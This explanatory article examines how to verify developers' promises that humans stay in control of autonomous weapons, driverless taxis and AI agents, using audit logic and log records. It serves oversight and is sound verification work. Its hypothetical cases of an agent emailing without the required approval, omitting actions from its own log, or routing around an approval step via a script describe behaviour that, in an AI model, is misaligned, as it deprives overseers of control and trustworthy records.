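# How to verify developers' claims that humans stay in control of autonomous systems

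## What developers promise about human control

An autonomous system carries out a task without a person directing each step. Examples include drones that find their own targets, driverless taxis, and AI agents, which are programs that use language models to write and run code, send messages or operate other software. The companies that build these systems make human-control commitments, which are public statements, policies or contract terms in which they say that people decide, approve, supervise or can stop what the system does.

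Legislators, military buyers and passengers rely on developers' promises of human control because few of them see inside the system. These promises are hard to check partly because evidence is lacking, but the first problem is their ambiguous wording. The same phrase can describe a soldier who picks out a single tank and a soldier who switches on a gun and lets it choose its targets.

### In, on and out of the loop

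The usual terms for human control describe the machine's operation as a loop in which it senses, decides, acts and starts again. A person is *in the loop* if the system cannot take an action until that person approves it. A person is *on the loop* if the system acts by itself while the person watches and can intervene. People are *out of the loop* if nobody can intervene in time to affect the outcome.

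The US Department of Defense defines its own categories in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). An autonomous weapon, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon whose operator can break off an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. A semi-autonomous weapon is "intended to only engage" individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, equates semi-autonomous with in the loop, operator-supervised with on the loop, and fully autonomous with out of the loop.

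The term "in the loop" matches "semi-autonomous" only loosely. Fire-and-forget missiles count as semi-autonomous, so a person is considered "in the loop" even though that person gives approval before launch and the missile does the rest. Some missiles that lock on to a target only after launch also qualify, if the crew's tactics make it likely that the seeker will find only the chosen targets.

The word "intended" also matters because it defines the category by planned use rather than capability. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), some weapons capable of full autonomy are semi-autonomous in the field only because of doctrine and policy. An engineer could not tell from such a weapon's hardware which category it belonged to.

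It is also unclear how much a single approval covers. The Pentagon's definition of a target group excludes a whole class, such as every tank of a given model, but allows "a particular formation of enemy tanks". Just Security describes a case in which a brigade sends a drone swarm against a tank formation that scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The definition does not settle whether the swarm may now hunt them one by one under the original approval.

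Weapons that fire without a human approving each shot have existed for decades. *What does "human in the loop" actually mean?* (Saxton, 2026) describes Phalanx, a gun that the US Navy has carried since 1980 to shoot down incoming missiles. In automatic mode it detects, tracks and fires with no human input, because a sea-skimming missile leaves the crew two or three seconds to react. The crew decides when to switch the gun on and off.

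### Meaningful human control and the Pentagon's alternative

Diplomats and campaigners tend to use a different term, "meaningful human control". The British campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase in a 2013 paper on UK policy, and by May 2014 it was a major theme of the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. It has never had an agreed meaning. The Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is “Meaningful Human Control” in LAWS Regulation?* (2025) points out that Article 36 itself used the phrase both for something a government should ensure over each individual attack and for the threshold below which a weapon counts as fully autonomous and nobody should develop it.

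In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, Horowitz and Scharre (2015) warned that without a definition the phrase "meaningful human control" would be "an empty platitude". They tried to define it by comparing what its advocates said with how soldiers use existing weapons, and arrived at three components: operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon; they know enough about the target, the weapon and the situation to judge whether the attack is lawful; and the weapon's design and testing, together with the operators' training, make control effective. This standard is less demanding than it may sound, because in their view a fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft too distant to see has meaningful control, despite having seconds to decide and depending entirely on sensors and computers.

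States have since supplied a longer list, which the UN Secretary-General published in a 2024 report. On the Lieber Institute's summary, people should keep:

- enough information about the weapon and its surroundings;
- the ability to exercise the judgment that the law of war requires;
- the power to limit tasks and targets;
- the power to limit duration, area and scale of use;
- the power to change the mission;
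- the power to interrupt the system or switch it off.

An inspector could test for an off switch, but human judgment is much harder to test for because states disagree about how much of it the law of war requires.

The United States objected to the whole approach, arguing that "a focus on 'control' would obscure rather than clarify" the real difficulties. Since 2012, its own Directive 3000.09 has required weapon designs to leave commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service explains that this means human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, not manual control of it. A commander who sends an autonomous weapon into a defined area for an hour, after weighing the risks, could meet the standard without approving individual strikes. American diplomats said in 2016 that they had deliberately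 left the term vague because the right level of judgment changes with the setting. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for keeping the ambiguous wording when it revised the directive that year.

So the directive contains no general requirement for a human in the loop. It defines weapons that choose and attack targets with no further human input, and it sets out a route for approving them. The Congressional Research Service also states that US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons. Officials sometimes speak as though the directive did require a human in the loop. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a news article from June 2026, a Defense Department official cites the directive to support the claim that the military's use of autonomy has "always" kept a human operator "in the loop". The official was either wrong or using "in the loop" to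 mean only that a person had switched the weapon on.

The policy is also narrower and less stable than a company's reference to "Pentagon rules" might suggest. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic noted that the 2023 edition binds the Defense Department but not the CIA, which has flown its own armed drones. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that. A contractor that promises to follow the directive is therefore promising to follow rules the Pentagon can change. Congress may fix some of them in law. Liang's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a committee draft that would define "appropriate" judgment as human supervision, a means of intervening or ending an attack, a fallback to manual control, and records of how the system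 selected its targets.

### What the three industries say

Anduril, an American maker of drones and military software, has described the human role in its Altius drones in two ways. Its marketing promises an "operator on the loop" and refers to "teams of low-cost autonomous systems under the command of a single human operator". In a 2023 interview, its chief executive gave a stricter account, in which the drone finds a possible target and the operator must then decide whether to strike or abort, which would put the operator in the loop. Just Security compared the statements and considers them compatible, because the drone could complete the mission alone but its design and operating procedure make it wait. Still, someone who heard only the interview would expect tighter human control than someone who read only the marketing.

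Driverless-taxi firms claim nearly the opposite. In a May 2024 post about the staff who help its cars remotely, Alphabet's Waymo wrote that the driving software can request advice from them in a confusing situation but "is in control of the vehicle at all times".

That sentence depends on a distinction in J3016, a standard from the engineers' association SAE International that defines terms for automated driving. The standard defines the *dynamic driving task* as steering, braking, accelerating, watching the road and responding to it moment to moment. The task does not include choosing the destination. In *remote driving*, a person at a distance performs some or all of that task in real time. In *remote assistance*, a person at a distance gives information or advice to a driverless car that cannot handle a situation, so that the trip can continue, but the car's software keeps driving. In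 SAE's example, a car stops at unexpected roadworks, a remote worker supplies a new path around them, and the software drives along it. This counts as assistance even though a person chose the path. Waymo's sentence can therefore be true by SAE's definitions even if its staff make some of the most important decisions.

AI laboratories' promises are more like those of the weapons makers. In August 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wrote in a framework for agents that "humans should retain control over how their goals are pursued", particularly before high-stakes decisions. Its example was Claude Code, a programming agent that by default must ask before it changes anything, though users can grant it standing permission for routine work. A user who does so moves from being in the loop to being on the loop, and is out of the loop once they stop watching. Anthropic has also made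 a promise about how customers use its products. It declined to let the Pentagon use them in fully autonomous weapons, a limit that the Pentagon rejected on 27 February 2026, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026). Keeping that kind of promise depends on what the customer does after delivery, which the developer may have no way to observe.

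### Who gains from which exaggeration

A weapons maker usually gains by making the human role sound large. This softens legal and political objections, and a weapon that the Pentagon classes as purely semi-autonomous avoids the senior review that the directive requires for many autonomous ones. The incentive can reverse with a different audience. Contractors describe their products in whatever terms win contracts, according to Just Security, and an army that expects the enemy to jam its radio links will pay for a drone that needs no operator.

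AI laboratories are in a similar position. They promise human approval to reassure regulators and corporate customers, and the person who clicked "approve" then shares the blame when an agent deletes the wrong files. But the laboratories also sell agents by advertising how long they can work unattended.

Driverless-car firms sell driving without a human driver, so they have an interest in making the human role sound small. If remote staff turned out to be doing much of the driving, a firm would have higher labour costs than investors assumed, and regulators might ask whether those staff need driving licences. Makers of driver-assistance systems, which steer and brake while the person at the wheel must supervise throughout, instead have reason to insist that the driver is in charge, because responsibility for a crash then tends to fall on the driver. Tesla sells such a system as "Full Self-Driving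 (Supervised)", a name that advertises autonomy but still assigns responsibility to the driver.

All of this indicates which direction any errors are likely to be in, and is a reason for checkers to read the sales brochure as well as the safety page. It doesn't show that any particular statement is false.

### Four different promises

"Human control" can refer to at least four separate undertakings, and a company that makes one has not made the others.

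| What a person does | Weapon | Driverless car | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves each action | An operator selects the target before the weapon can attack | Remote staff confirm a manoeuvre before the car makes it | The user accepts each command before the agent runs it |
| Supervises | An operator watches engagements as they happen | Staff watch live video from the car | Someone follows the agent's work as it proceeds |
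| Can stop the system | The operator can call off an attack | Staff or a passenger can make the car pull over | The user or the developer can halt the agent or cut off its access |
| Answers for the result | A commander is accountable under the law of war | The company or the driver is liable for a crash | The developer or the customer bears the loss |

A system can have one kind of human control without another. Nobody approves the individual shots of Phalanx, a naval defense gun, but the crew can turn it off. An operator who watches a screen but has no time to react is supervising the system without being able to stop it.

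A developer that promises people can stop a system also needs to specify who those people are. Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands* that the June 2026 memorandum bars companies from disabling AI models they have already supplied to the military. A laboratory's public claim that it can shut down its models may therefore be true for every customer except the military.

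Answerability is the easiest of the four to promise, since it requires nothing of the machine. The official who spoke to NOTUS placed responsibility for lawful use on "the human operator and the chain of command". That can be legally correct even if the operator had no chance to change the outcome. Horowitz and Scharre therefore separated the concern that nobody will answer for a wrongful strike from the concern that a weapon which behaves lawfully in normal use may fail and hit many wrong targets before anyone can stop it.

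Some human decisions fit none of the first three rows because people make them in advance. Engineers choose the training data, and commanders set the area, the duration and the permitted targets. Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* argues that these earlier choices often shape events more than the operator does, and that states should therefore specify where, when and by whom people exercise judgment. This is a fair point, but if design decisions alone count as human control, developers can claim it for almost any system, since people design every machine.

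The outsiders who might check these promises have very different powers. Regulators can demand data from the firms they license. Customers, above all defence ministries, can test a system before they buy it and write conditions into the contract, although they may share the seller's interest in a reassuring account. Auditors see what the company agrees to show them. Courts can compel documents and testimony, usually after someone has been harmed. Journalists depend on insiders, leaks and public records. The UN weapons talks could produce common definitions, but they have no inspectors.

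Developers and outsiders can also disagree about what happened. A 2021 report to the UN Security Council described the use of Kargu-2 drones in Libya to find and attack convoys and retreating fighters without a data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drones had acted fully autonomously. STM, the Turkish manufacturer, disputes that conclusion and maintains that a human operator carries out the Kargu-2's precision strikes.

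## Turning a promise into a claim that can be checked

STM says that a human operator carries out the Kargu-2's precision strikes, but its statement does not specify which strikes it covers, which records would confirm it or who keeps those records. Even an investigator with all of STM's files would have to decide what counts as a precision strike and what counts as an operator carrying one out. STM could then reject the findings by defining those terms differently.

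Before AI agents came into wide use, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) urged AI developers in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* to make "verifiable claims", meaning falsifiable statements that evidence and arguments can show to be more or less likely. Their examples ranged from a promise to follow specified rules on data use to a promise to act in line with society's interests. They thought many such claims were too vague to assess from public information, and they conceded that some important claims cannot be verified at all. Most of their recommendations are ways to produce evidence, such as outside audits, audit trails and secure hardware. They did not set out a procedure for deciding whether an individual claim is true.

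### Four elements and three verdicts

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, offers such a procedure. A claim about an agent is an *auditable claim* if it specifies four things before anyone looks at the evidence:

- the policy that the agent's actions are supposed to meet, and which version of it;
- the actions and the period that the claim covers;
- the records needed to settle it, which the checker must be able to obtain, and who writes each one;
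- the decision rule that turns those records into a verdict.

The claim "Our agent is safe" fails on all four. Who writes a record matters because the record is only as trustworthy as its writer and anyone who could have changed it since.

Most human-control commitments amount to a claim that every action of some kind met some policy. Zhao defines three verdicts for such claims. The claim is *contradicted* if the records show that at least one action within its scope broke the policy. If the breach is that something is missing, such as an approval, the record that should contain it must be complete for the relevant period. The claim is *supported* if there is evidence that the records captured every action in scope, and each of those actions met the policy. Otherwise it is *undecidable*, and the auditor must name the missing record.

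The third verdict comes from an earlier framework for judging single actions. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) showed that one missing log field can make a whole class of policies impossible to check. If a policy requires prior approval but the log format has no place to record approvals, a checker cannot tell whether the agent complied, however many entries the log contains. Zhao extends the idea from one action to many, so the checker also needs evidence that no action is missing from the records.

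Much of the method for making a promise checkable comes from accountancy. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) governs professional checks on statements other than historical financial accounts. Before accepting a job, the practitioner must establish that suitable criteria exist and must expect to be able to get the evidence needed. Vague descriptions of expectations do not qualify as criteria. If either condition is not met and the client cannot fix the problem, the practitioner must decline the assurance engagement unless the law requires it. An accountant following the standard would therefore have to refuse to certify a claim as vague as "humans stay in control".

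Zhao also borrows a distinction from ISA 315, a standard for financial audits. *Occurrence* means that the recorded events happened, and *completeness* means that every event that should be in the record is there. A study guide from ACCA, an accountancy body, explains that auditors test the two in opposite directions. To test occurrence, they pick a sale in the ledger and trace it back to the customer's order. To test completeness, they start from the orders and look for each one in the ledger. Someone who starts from a developer's own log and checks its entries against outside evidence is testing only occurrence.

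Zhao's method leaves out materiality, sampling and the auditor's independence, all of which a professional engagement would address. Without materiality, the verdicts are harsh. An accountant usually says that a statement is fair "in all material respects", whereas under Zhao's rule one bad email in ten thousand affects the verdict as much as a thousand would. A developer that expects occasional failures would do better to promise a rate than to write "every", and the decision rule would then have to state how to count failures.

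### One email claim, five states of the evidence

In Zhao's worked example, a firm's agent reads a folder of documents, summarises them and emails them out. The firm states that "a person approves every external email". Zhao constructed the records for teaching, without running an agent.

The rewritten claim is that between 1 and 31 March 2026, every email with an attachment that the agent sent to an external address met version 3 of policy P-7. Under P-7, each such email must be covered by a *grant*, a permission issued by an authorization server separate from the agent. The grant must specify the recipient and the attachment's hash, a fingerprint computed from the file that changes if the file does. A signed-in person must have approved the grant before the agent sent the email. One grant can list several documents for the same recipient, so a person can approve them together.

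Three logs are relevant to the claim. The agent writes its own log, the authorization server logs grants, and the mail gateway, which every external email must pass through, logs deliveries.

In **State A**, the auditor has only the agent's configuration, which allows email to any domain and includes an approval step. The auditor cannot determine whether the March claim is true, because the configuration shows what the agent could do but doesn't record what it sent.

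In State B, all three records agree about an email labelled tx-19. The server logged a user's approval for that recipient and that file at 10:02:11, and the gateway logged the delivery four seconds later with a matching hash. This email met P-7. The March claim is still unsupported because the auditor has not yet matched every other delivery to a grant.

**State C.** One email contradicts the March claim. On 6 March the agent sent tx-23, with an attachment, to an outside press address. The agent's chat interface had logged a confirmation under the user's account. The gateway recorded the delivery, but the server's log contains no grant that covers it. That log is complete for the whole period in which someone could have issued one.

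The claim still fails despite the confirmation, because the agent's own interface wrote the confirmation and P-7 requires a grant from the server. But the user may have read the email, clicked "yes" and meant it, in which case a person did approve tx-23 in the everyday sense. Zhao's version covers fewer emails than the firm's original sentence but is stricter about what counts as approval, so an email can contradict Zhao's version without proving the original false. A reporter could accurately write that an email went out without the permission the firm's policy requires, but the evidence doesn't show that nobody approved it.

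**State D.** Another email, tx-31, also has no grant in any surviving record. But a storage migration lost the server's log for the hour in question, and the agent's entry lacks the identifier that would link it to entries elsewhere. A grant may have existed and been lost with the log, so the verdict on this email is undecidable. For tx-23, the auditor could check the place where a grant would have been and see that there was none.

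This is logically right, but it creates an awkward incentive, because a firm can escape a finding that it broke its policy by losing the relevant log. Zhao's partial remedy is to report the loss as a separate record-keeping failure, which leaves open who should bear the uncertainty. The IAASB distinguishes documents destroyed by accident from limits that the client imposes on the auditor, and such limits may change how the auditor judges the risk of the whole engagement. It also treats a client's refusal to provide a requested statement as evidence. A buyer could go further by making loss of the log a breach of contract.

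**State E.** The agent's log is signed and hash-chained (each entry includes a hash of the one before), and the signatures and chain pass verification. The log lists three external emails with attachments, but the gateway lists four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that bypasses its log, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. P-7 covers only what the agent sent, so the fourth email stays undecidable until some record, such as the gateway's note of which program connected to it, identifies the sender. The signature is evidence of *integrity*, meaning that nobody altered the entries supplied, but not evidence that the log is complete.

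### Why one exception is enough and a clean log is not

The difference between contradicting and supporting a claim follows from a short formal argument, which rests on these assumptions:

- The audited party, meaning the agent and the team that runs it, may leave an action out of its records but never records an action it did not take.
- Independent writers, such as the gateway, accurately record whatever passes through them, and the audited party cannot alter or forge what they write.
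- An approval that an independent writer records under a signed-in account came from the holder of that account.

A *world* is one complete history of the period, including the records. Let R(w) be the records the auditor reads in world w, and let f be the decision rule, so f(R(w)) is the verdict. The rule is *sound* if it returns "supported" only in worlds where the claim is true and "contradicted" only in worlds where it is false.

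**Same-records lemma.** Suppose the claim is true in world w₁ and false in world w₂, but both worlds produce the same records, R(w₁) = R(w₂). Because the records are identical, a rule must return the same verdict in both worlds. "Supported" would be wrong in w₂ and "contradicted" would be wrong in w₁, so a sound rule must return "undecidable" in both.

Suppose that in w₁ the agent sends two emails, a and b, both with valid grants. In w₂ it also sends c, without a grant, and leaves c out of its log. The agent's log is the same in both worlds, so an auditor who has only that log cannot tell them apart. If the auditor also has the gateway's records, and these show that the agent sent c, the evidence differs between the worlds and the lemma no longer rules out a verdict.

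The **one-exception proposition** applies when the policy requires a grant for every action in scope. If the records establish that such an action took place, and a complete log of grants contains none that covers it, the claim must be false. The records can establish that the action happened because independent writers are accurate and the audited party does not invent actions. For tx-23, part of the proof is the agent's own entry, which identifies the agent as the sender.

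Three corollaries give conditions without which a sound rule can never return "supported":

- **Coverage.** The independent records must be able to reveal a violating action. Otherwise, for any world in which the claim is true, there is another with the same records in which the agent broke the policy once and left it out.
- **Authorization.** Where the policy requires a person to approve each action along with the details that determine its effect, such as the recipient and the file, the independent records must contain that approval for every action. If only the agent recorded it, the same records fit a world in which nobody approved anything.
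- **Completeness.** Signatures, hash chains and copies lodged with an outsider cannot make up for missing coverage, because leaving out an action changes none of them. Experiments in *Hearsay* (2026) point the same way.

These conditions are necessary and not sufficient. A gateway that some emails can bypass, for example, does not provide coverage.

If nobody discovers a violation for a month, that does not support a claim of human control for people outside the company, however many log entries the developer publishes. To support the claim, a *second writer*, meaning a party or component outside the developer's control, must keep its own record of the same actions.

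Contradicting a promise takes less evidence than confirming it, but it isn't always easy. A journalist with one leaked delivery record could contradict a promise that an agent never emails outsiders. The same record would not contradict a promise that a person approves each email, because the approval might be in a log the journalist hasn't seen. Promises of human approval are usually broken when an approval is missing, and showing that it is missing takes a complete log of approvals, which the company or its customer normally holds.

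### When the second writer is wrong

The assumption that independent writers are accurate is the weakest of the three. In September 2024, Microsoft partly lost more than two weeks of security logs because of a bug in its monitoring software, Cybersecurity Dive reported. The affected products included Entra, Microsoft's sign-in service, the kind of system that would act as the authorization server in Zhao's example. Microsoft said it had told all affected customers, but the security researcher Kevin Beaumont knew of two that had lost data and had not been told.

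The verdict depends on whether the auditor knows about such a gap. A known gap in the log of grants leads to "undecidable", as with tx-31. An auditor who doesn't know about it would treat the log as complete, find no grant and wrongly conclude that the agent broke the policy. An unnoticed gap in the gateway's log could also lead the auditor to miss an email that is absent from the agent's record too, and the auditor might then return "supported" when the claim was false.

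Other reports also describe gaps in Microsoft's logs. Knowles (2026), in *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio*, found that a Microsoft platform for building agents did not log some administrative changes that its documentation listed as logged, and that part of the problem returned after a fix. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218* describes a reported flaw that let people use Microsoft's Copilot assistant to read files without leaving an entry in the audit log. Microsoft fixed that flaw in August 2025. The IAASB treats evidence from outside the organization being audited as generally more reliable, but cautions that an outside source may lack knowledge or objectivity.

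The proofs are still valid, since they show only what follows if the assumptions hold, but the claim that the log is complete needs its own evidence. Knowles found the gaps by performing a set of actions and checking which ones appeared in the log. An auditor could test a mail gateway the same way, by sending a known number of emails and counting the entries.

The example also uses a fairly weak sense of independence. The agent's operators, the identity team and the IT department all work for the same firm, and Zhao notes that no one outside it holds a copy to check the agent's log against. Separate departments protect against a faulty agent or a careless team, but much less against managers willing to alter all three records. The assumption about accounts is fragile too, since State E depends on the possibility that a person and an agent shared one.

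Zhao did not test the method but proposes a trial. Researchers would plant known violations in a complete set of records, then delete fields, whole records or the independent log, and re-sign a trimmed version of the agent's log. They would measure how long each check took and how often auditors reached the right verdict, including "undecidable" where that was correct. Until someone runs this trial, the method's main support is the logic above and its resemblance to ordinary audit practice.

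### A weapons promise rewritten

The method applies to other autonomous systems with little change. Suppose a drone maker advertises that "a human approves every strike". An auditable version of this claim might read as follows.

| Element | Entry |
|---|---|
| Policy and version | Engagement Rule 4, version 2: before a drone releases a weapon, an operator signed in under a personal account must approve an order that names the target or target group, the area and an expiry time. Any release outside those limits needs a new approval. |
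| Actions and period | Every weapon that the maker's Model X drones released in one theatre of war from 1 to 30 September 2026, whichever service flew the drone and whatever it called the mission |
| Records and writers | Onboard log (the maker's software); approval log (a command server that the military runs); munitions ledger (the staff who issue weapons and count those that come back) |
| Decision rule | Contradicted if the records establish a release in scope and a complete approval log has no order covering it. Supported if the ledger and the onboard logs together account for every release and each one falls within an approved order. Otherwise undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record. |

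The claim counts weapon releases because "strike" can be defined in different ways. Military Times' *The U.S. military's stats on deadly airstrikes are wrong* (2017) revealed that the US Air Force's public database listed 615 airstrikes in Afghanistan for 2016, when American forces had carried out 1,071. Army helicopters and armed drones carried out the missing 456. A senior Army official argued that Apache helicopters supporting ground troops conduct "close combat attacks", not airstrikes. An auditor who treated the database as complete would have missed 43 per cent of the airstrikes, with no sign that any were missing. The database omitted strikes by piloted aircraft as well as drones, so the episode is evidence about counting rather than autonomy. A single airstrike can also involve several aircraft, targets and weapons, which makes airstrikes hard to match against approvals.

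The area and the expiry time address the case Just Security described, in which tanks scatter. If a formation breaks up and some of its tanks leave the named area, the original approval no longer covers them. A different policy could let the drones follow, and a claim based on it would be just as auditable, but either policy has to be chosen before the attack.

The military's server and ledger are independent records if the drone maker makes the promise, but not if the defence ministry does, because they then belong to the party being audited. The records would probably be classified, so a government inspector might be able to audit the claim while a campaign group could not. Even official inspectors need to test the data they receive. Military Times found that US inspectors general had drawn conclusions from the public airstrike data in reports to senior officials and Congress.

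The munitions ledger is also limited, because it would show that a weapon was gone but not when a drone released it or at what target. If the ledger showed 40 weapons gone and the onboard logs showed 39 releases, the remaining weapon might have been used in an unrecorded attack, lost in a crash or miscounted, and a verifier could neither confirm nor refute the claim.

The rewritten claim also covers much less than a reader might take "a human approves every strike" to mean. It leaves out the maker's other drones, and it does not cover whether the targets were lawful, whether software proposed them, or who is accountable for mistakes. It would be true even if an operator approved an order every few seconds without reading any of them.

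### What the records cannot reach

That operator illustrates an obvious objection to the whole method. People care whether a human understood and intended the action, and no log can record either. Zhao accepts this, acknowledging that even complete records would not show the intention behind the user's click on tx-23. Nor is a list of confirmations evidence that the people overseeing a high-risk system can do what the EU's AI Act requires, which is to understand the system's limitations and stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.

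A record can still capture some of what makes control effective. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) considers the question "was a human able to intervene?" The answer depends on whether, at the moment of decision, someone had the authority and enough time to stop the action. An ordinary log records only what the system did, when, and whether it had permission, so even an untampered log is not enough to answer the question. A log that also recorded who could override the system, and how long they had, could be enough. For the drone claim, that would mean recording when each order appeared on the operator's screen, when it was approved, and the last moment an abort command could have reached the drone.

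Janssen says these additions are necessary but not sufficient, because a record can contain all the right fields and still be false. The paper describes a plan to test the idea on panels of experts but reports no results. The argument is persuasive without them in a case this simple, since nobody can work out a time window from a log that omits it.

Records can rule out effective control more easily than they can establish it. If the drone attacked half a second after the order reached the screen, the operator cannot have weighed the order, even if the log shows an approval. If the operator had five minutes, they may have considered it or may have been looking elsewhere. More logging will not settle which happened, because that requires evidence about how people perform.

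### Claims too narrow to matter

A developer could also choose a claim so narrow that it means little even if true. The March claim already leaves out emails without attachments, although an agent can disclose a secret in the body of a message. A less scrupulous firm might pick a quiet month, or adopt a policy that lets one approval cover a thousand documents. Zhao's four elements would not prevent this, because they require the scope to be definite but not relevant.

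ISAE 3000, the accountants' standard, has a safeguard that Zhao's definition lacks, because it requires an engagement to have a "rational purpose". The IAASB lists questions to help judge this, including what the client wants to exclude and why, and who selected the criteria. The purpose is more likely to be rational if the people who will rely on the result helped choose the criteria. Specially designed criteria are unsuitable if they lead to a report that misleads its readers. In the standard's example, an organisation hires an auditor to report on programmes with good environmental results, and the auditor should consider whether the organisation has more significant programmes that did worse.

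For human-control commitments, this suggests that the buyer or the regulator should write the scope, or at least agree to it, before the developer hires anyone to check. Zhao's worksheet helps by putting the original sentence directly above the rewritten claim, which makes it easy to see which emails the claim leaves out. If the check had supported the March claim, the firm could have cited the verdict as proof only that the agent's emails with attachments met P-7 that month, not that "a person approves every external email".

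The scope also has to stay fixed once the check begins. The IAASB does not let a client switch from a stronger form of assurance to a weaker one just because the evidence for the stronger one could not be found. The same rule would stop a drone maker from dropping a week from its claim after learning that the approval log for that week was missing.

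## What a system's design can prove

The agent's configuration could not show by itself whether Zhao's March claim was true, but it was still useful. If the auditor had also known that no email could leave the firm without passing the approval step, they could have ruled out many of the things that might have gone wrong in March.

An *architecture disclosure* is information about how a system is built, including where it requires a person's approval and who can change or bypass that step. The details useful for checking a human-control commitment are those that would let an engineer predict what the system will do when that person says no, says nothing or cannot be reached.

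### What a disclosure should contain

A good disclosure traces the whole path from a recommendation to its effect. In a drone, that path might run from the software that spots a vehicle to the operator's screen, then from the operator's reply through the command link to the weapon's release. The disclosure also has to include any other route to the same effect. For example, an AI agent may need approval to use its email tool but be free to run a script that sends email.

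A disclosure should also give the exact point at which the system enforces approval. Telling a language model to ask first is weak enforcement, because the model may not follow the instruction. A program between the model and its tools can hold a command until someone approves it, whatever the model produces, but anyone who can edit that program can remove the hold. A separate server that alone has the credentials for the action, like the authorization server in Zhao's example, is harder to get round. An army can change an operating procedure with a memo, so where both design and procedure make a drone wait for its operator, as Just Security found with Anduril's Altius, a disclosure would have to separate the two.

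What a system does when it loses contact with its human operators matters as much as how it works normally. A drone that loses its radio link can return home, circle or continue its attack. If it is built to continue, no person is in the loop once the enemy jams the link. A driverless taxi whose remote staff do not answer can wait or pull over. An agent's software needs a rule for approval requests that nobody answers, and it will have some default behavior even if the developer never considered the case.

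It also matters who can change the settings. Claude Code's users can waive its approval step for routine work. An outsider would want to know whether an administrator, a software update or a firm that builds the model into its own product can do the same, and whether the change leaves a record.

Finally, a stop function should not depend on the thing it stops. A button that sends a request to a malfunctioning program works only if the part that reads the request still works. Cancelling an agent's credentials at the server works even if the agent is malfunctioning, although it doesn't undo what the agent has already started. Cutting a drone's power doesn't depend on its software either, but could make it crash if it is in flight.

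Official templates for AI documentation don't yet cover most of this. In July 2026, the US standards agency NIST released a draft, Amironesei and Dunietz's *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (2026), also known as NIST AI 300-1. Its templates are for datasets and models, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial Zero Draft for AI Documentation* (2026). The topic NIST first selected might have included whole systems, but NIST proposed to leave them out, according to a footnote in its *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on Documentation of AI datasets* (2025). The Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, has asked for stronger guidance on systems, as CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance* reports. One practical argument for the narrower scope is that a model has one maker, while a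 system depends on what each customer does with it. But approval steps and stop functions are mostly in the software around the model, so a developer could complete a model template faithfully without mentioning either.

### OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon

OpenAI has relied largely on architecture to support an important commitment to human control. On 27 February 2026, the day the Pentagon rejected Anthropic's limits, OpenAI agreed to supply models for the military's classified networks. The next day it explained the deal in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. The company listed three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions.

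OpenAI gave several reasons to believe that these lines would hold. The models run only in the cloud, not on "edge devices" such as a computer inside a drone. OpenAI runs the "safety stack" and does not supply models without guardrails. Engineers with security clearances help the government use the system, and cleared safety researchers are "in the loop". This use of "in the loop" is looser than usual, since nothing in the post suggests that these researchers approve individual uses beforehand.

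The company did not explain what its safety stack contains, but Anthropic's earlier classified deployment gives some idea of what such a stack can do. According to thezvi's *A Tale of Three Contracts*, the model could refuse requests, separate programs called classifiers could block requests or flag them for later analysis, and Anthropic's engineers could monitor queries.

OpenAI wrote that its architecture would let it "independently verify" that nobody crossed the red lines, partly by running and updating classifiers. A classifier run on every request could plausibly catch some violations, such as an analyst asking for a file on an American citizen. It is much less plausible that classifiers could verify human control over weapons, because a classifier is given the request and the model's answer but not what happens next. If a model returns a ranked list of targets, the same text might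 go to an officer who spends an hour reviewing it or to a program that passes it straight to a drone.

Anthropic's experience suggests that a supplier may know little about how its tools are used. According to *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026), a Bloomberg journalist asked Anthropic's chief executive whether the military had used the company's tools in a strike that killed Iranian schoolchildren, and he said he did not know. Missing data or secrecy inside the company could equally explain his answer, but neither explanation helps an outsider find out how the tools were used.

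OpenAI is independent of the Pentagon, so its monitoring could serve as a second writer for a promise the Pentagon makes. But the red lines are OpenAI's own promise, so OpenAI is the party under examination and cannot verify them "independently".

| Part of the design | What OpenAI has published | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Path to action | Models run in the cloud, not on edge devices | Which military systems receive the output, and what they do with it |
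| Enforcement of approval | OpenAI runs and updates classifiers | Whether any software holds an output until a person approves it |
| Failure of the link or the person | Nothing | Whether requests go through while a classifier is down |
| Control of settings | OpenAI keeps "full discretion" over the safety stack | What exceptions it has agreed with the Pentagon, if any |
| Stop function | OpenAI could terminate the contract over a violation | Whether it could cut off access at once, given the June 2026 memorandum that bars companies from disabling models the military already has |

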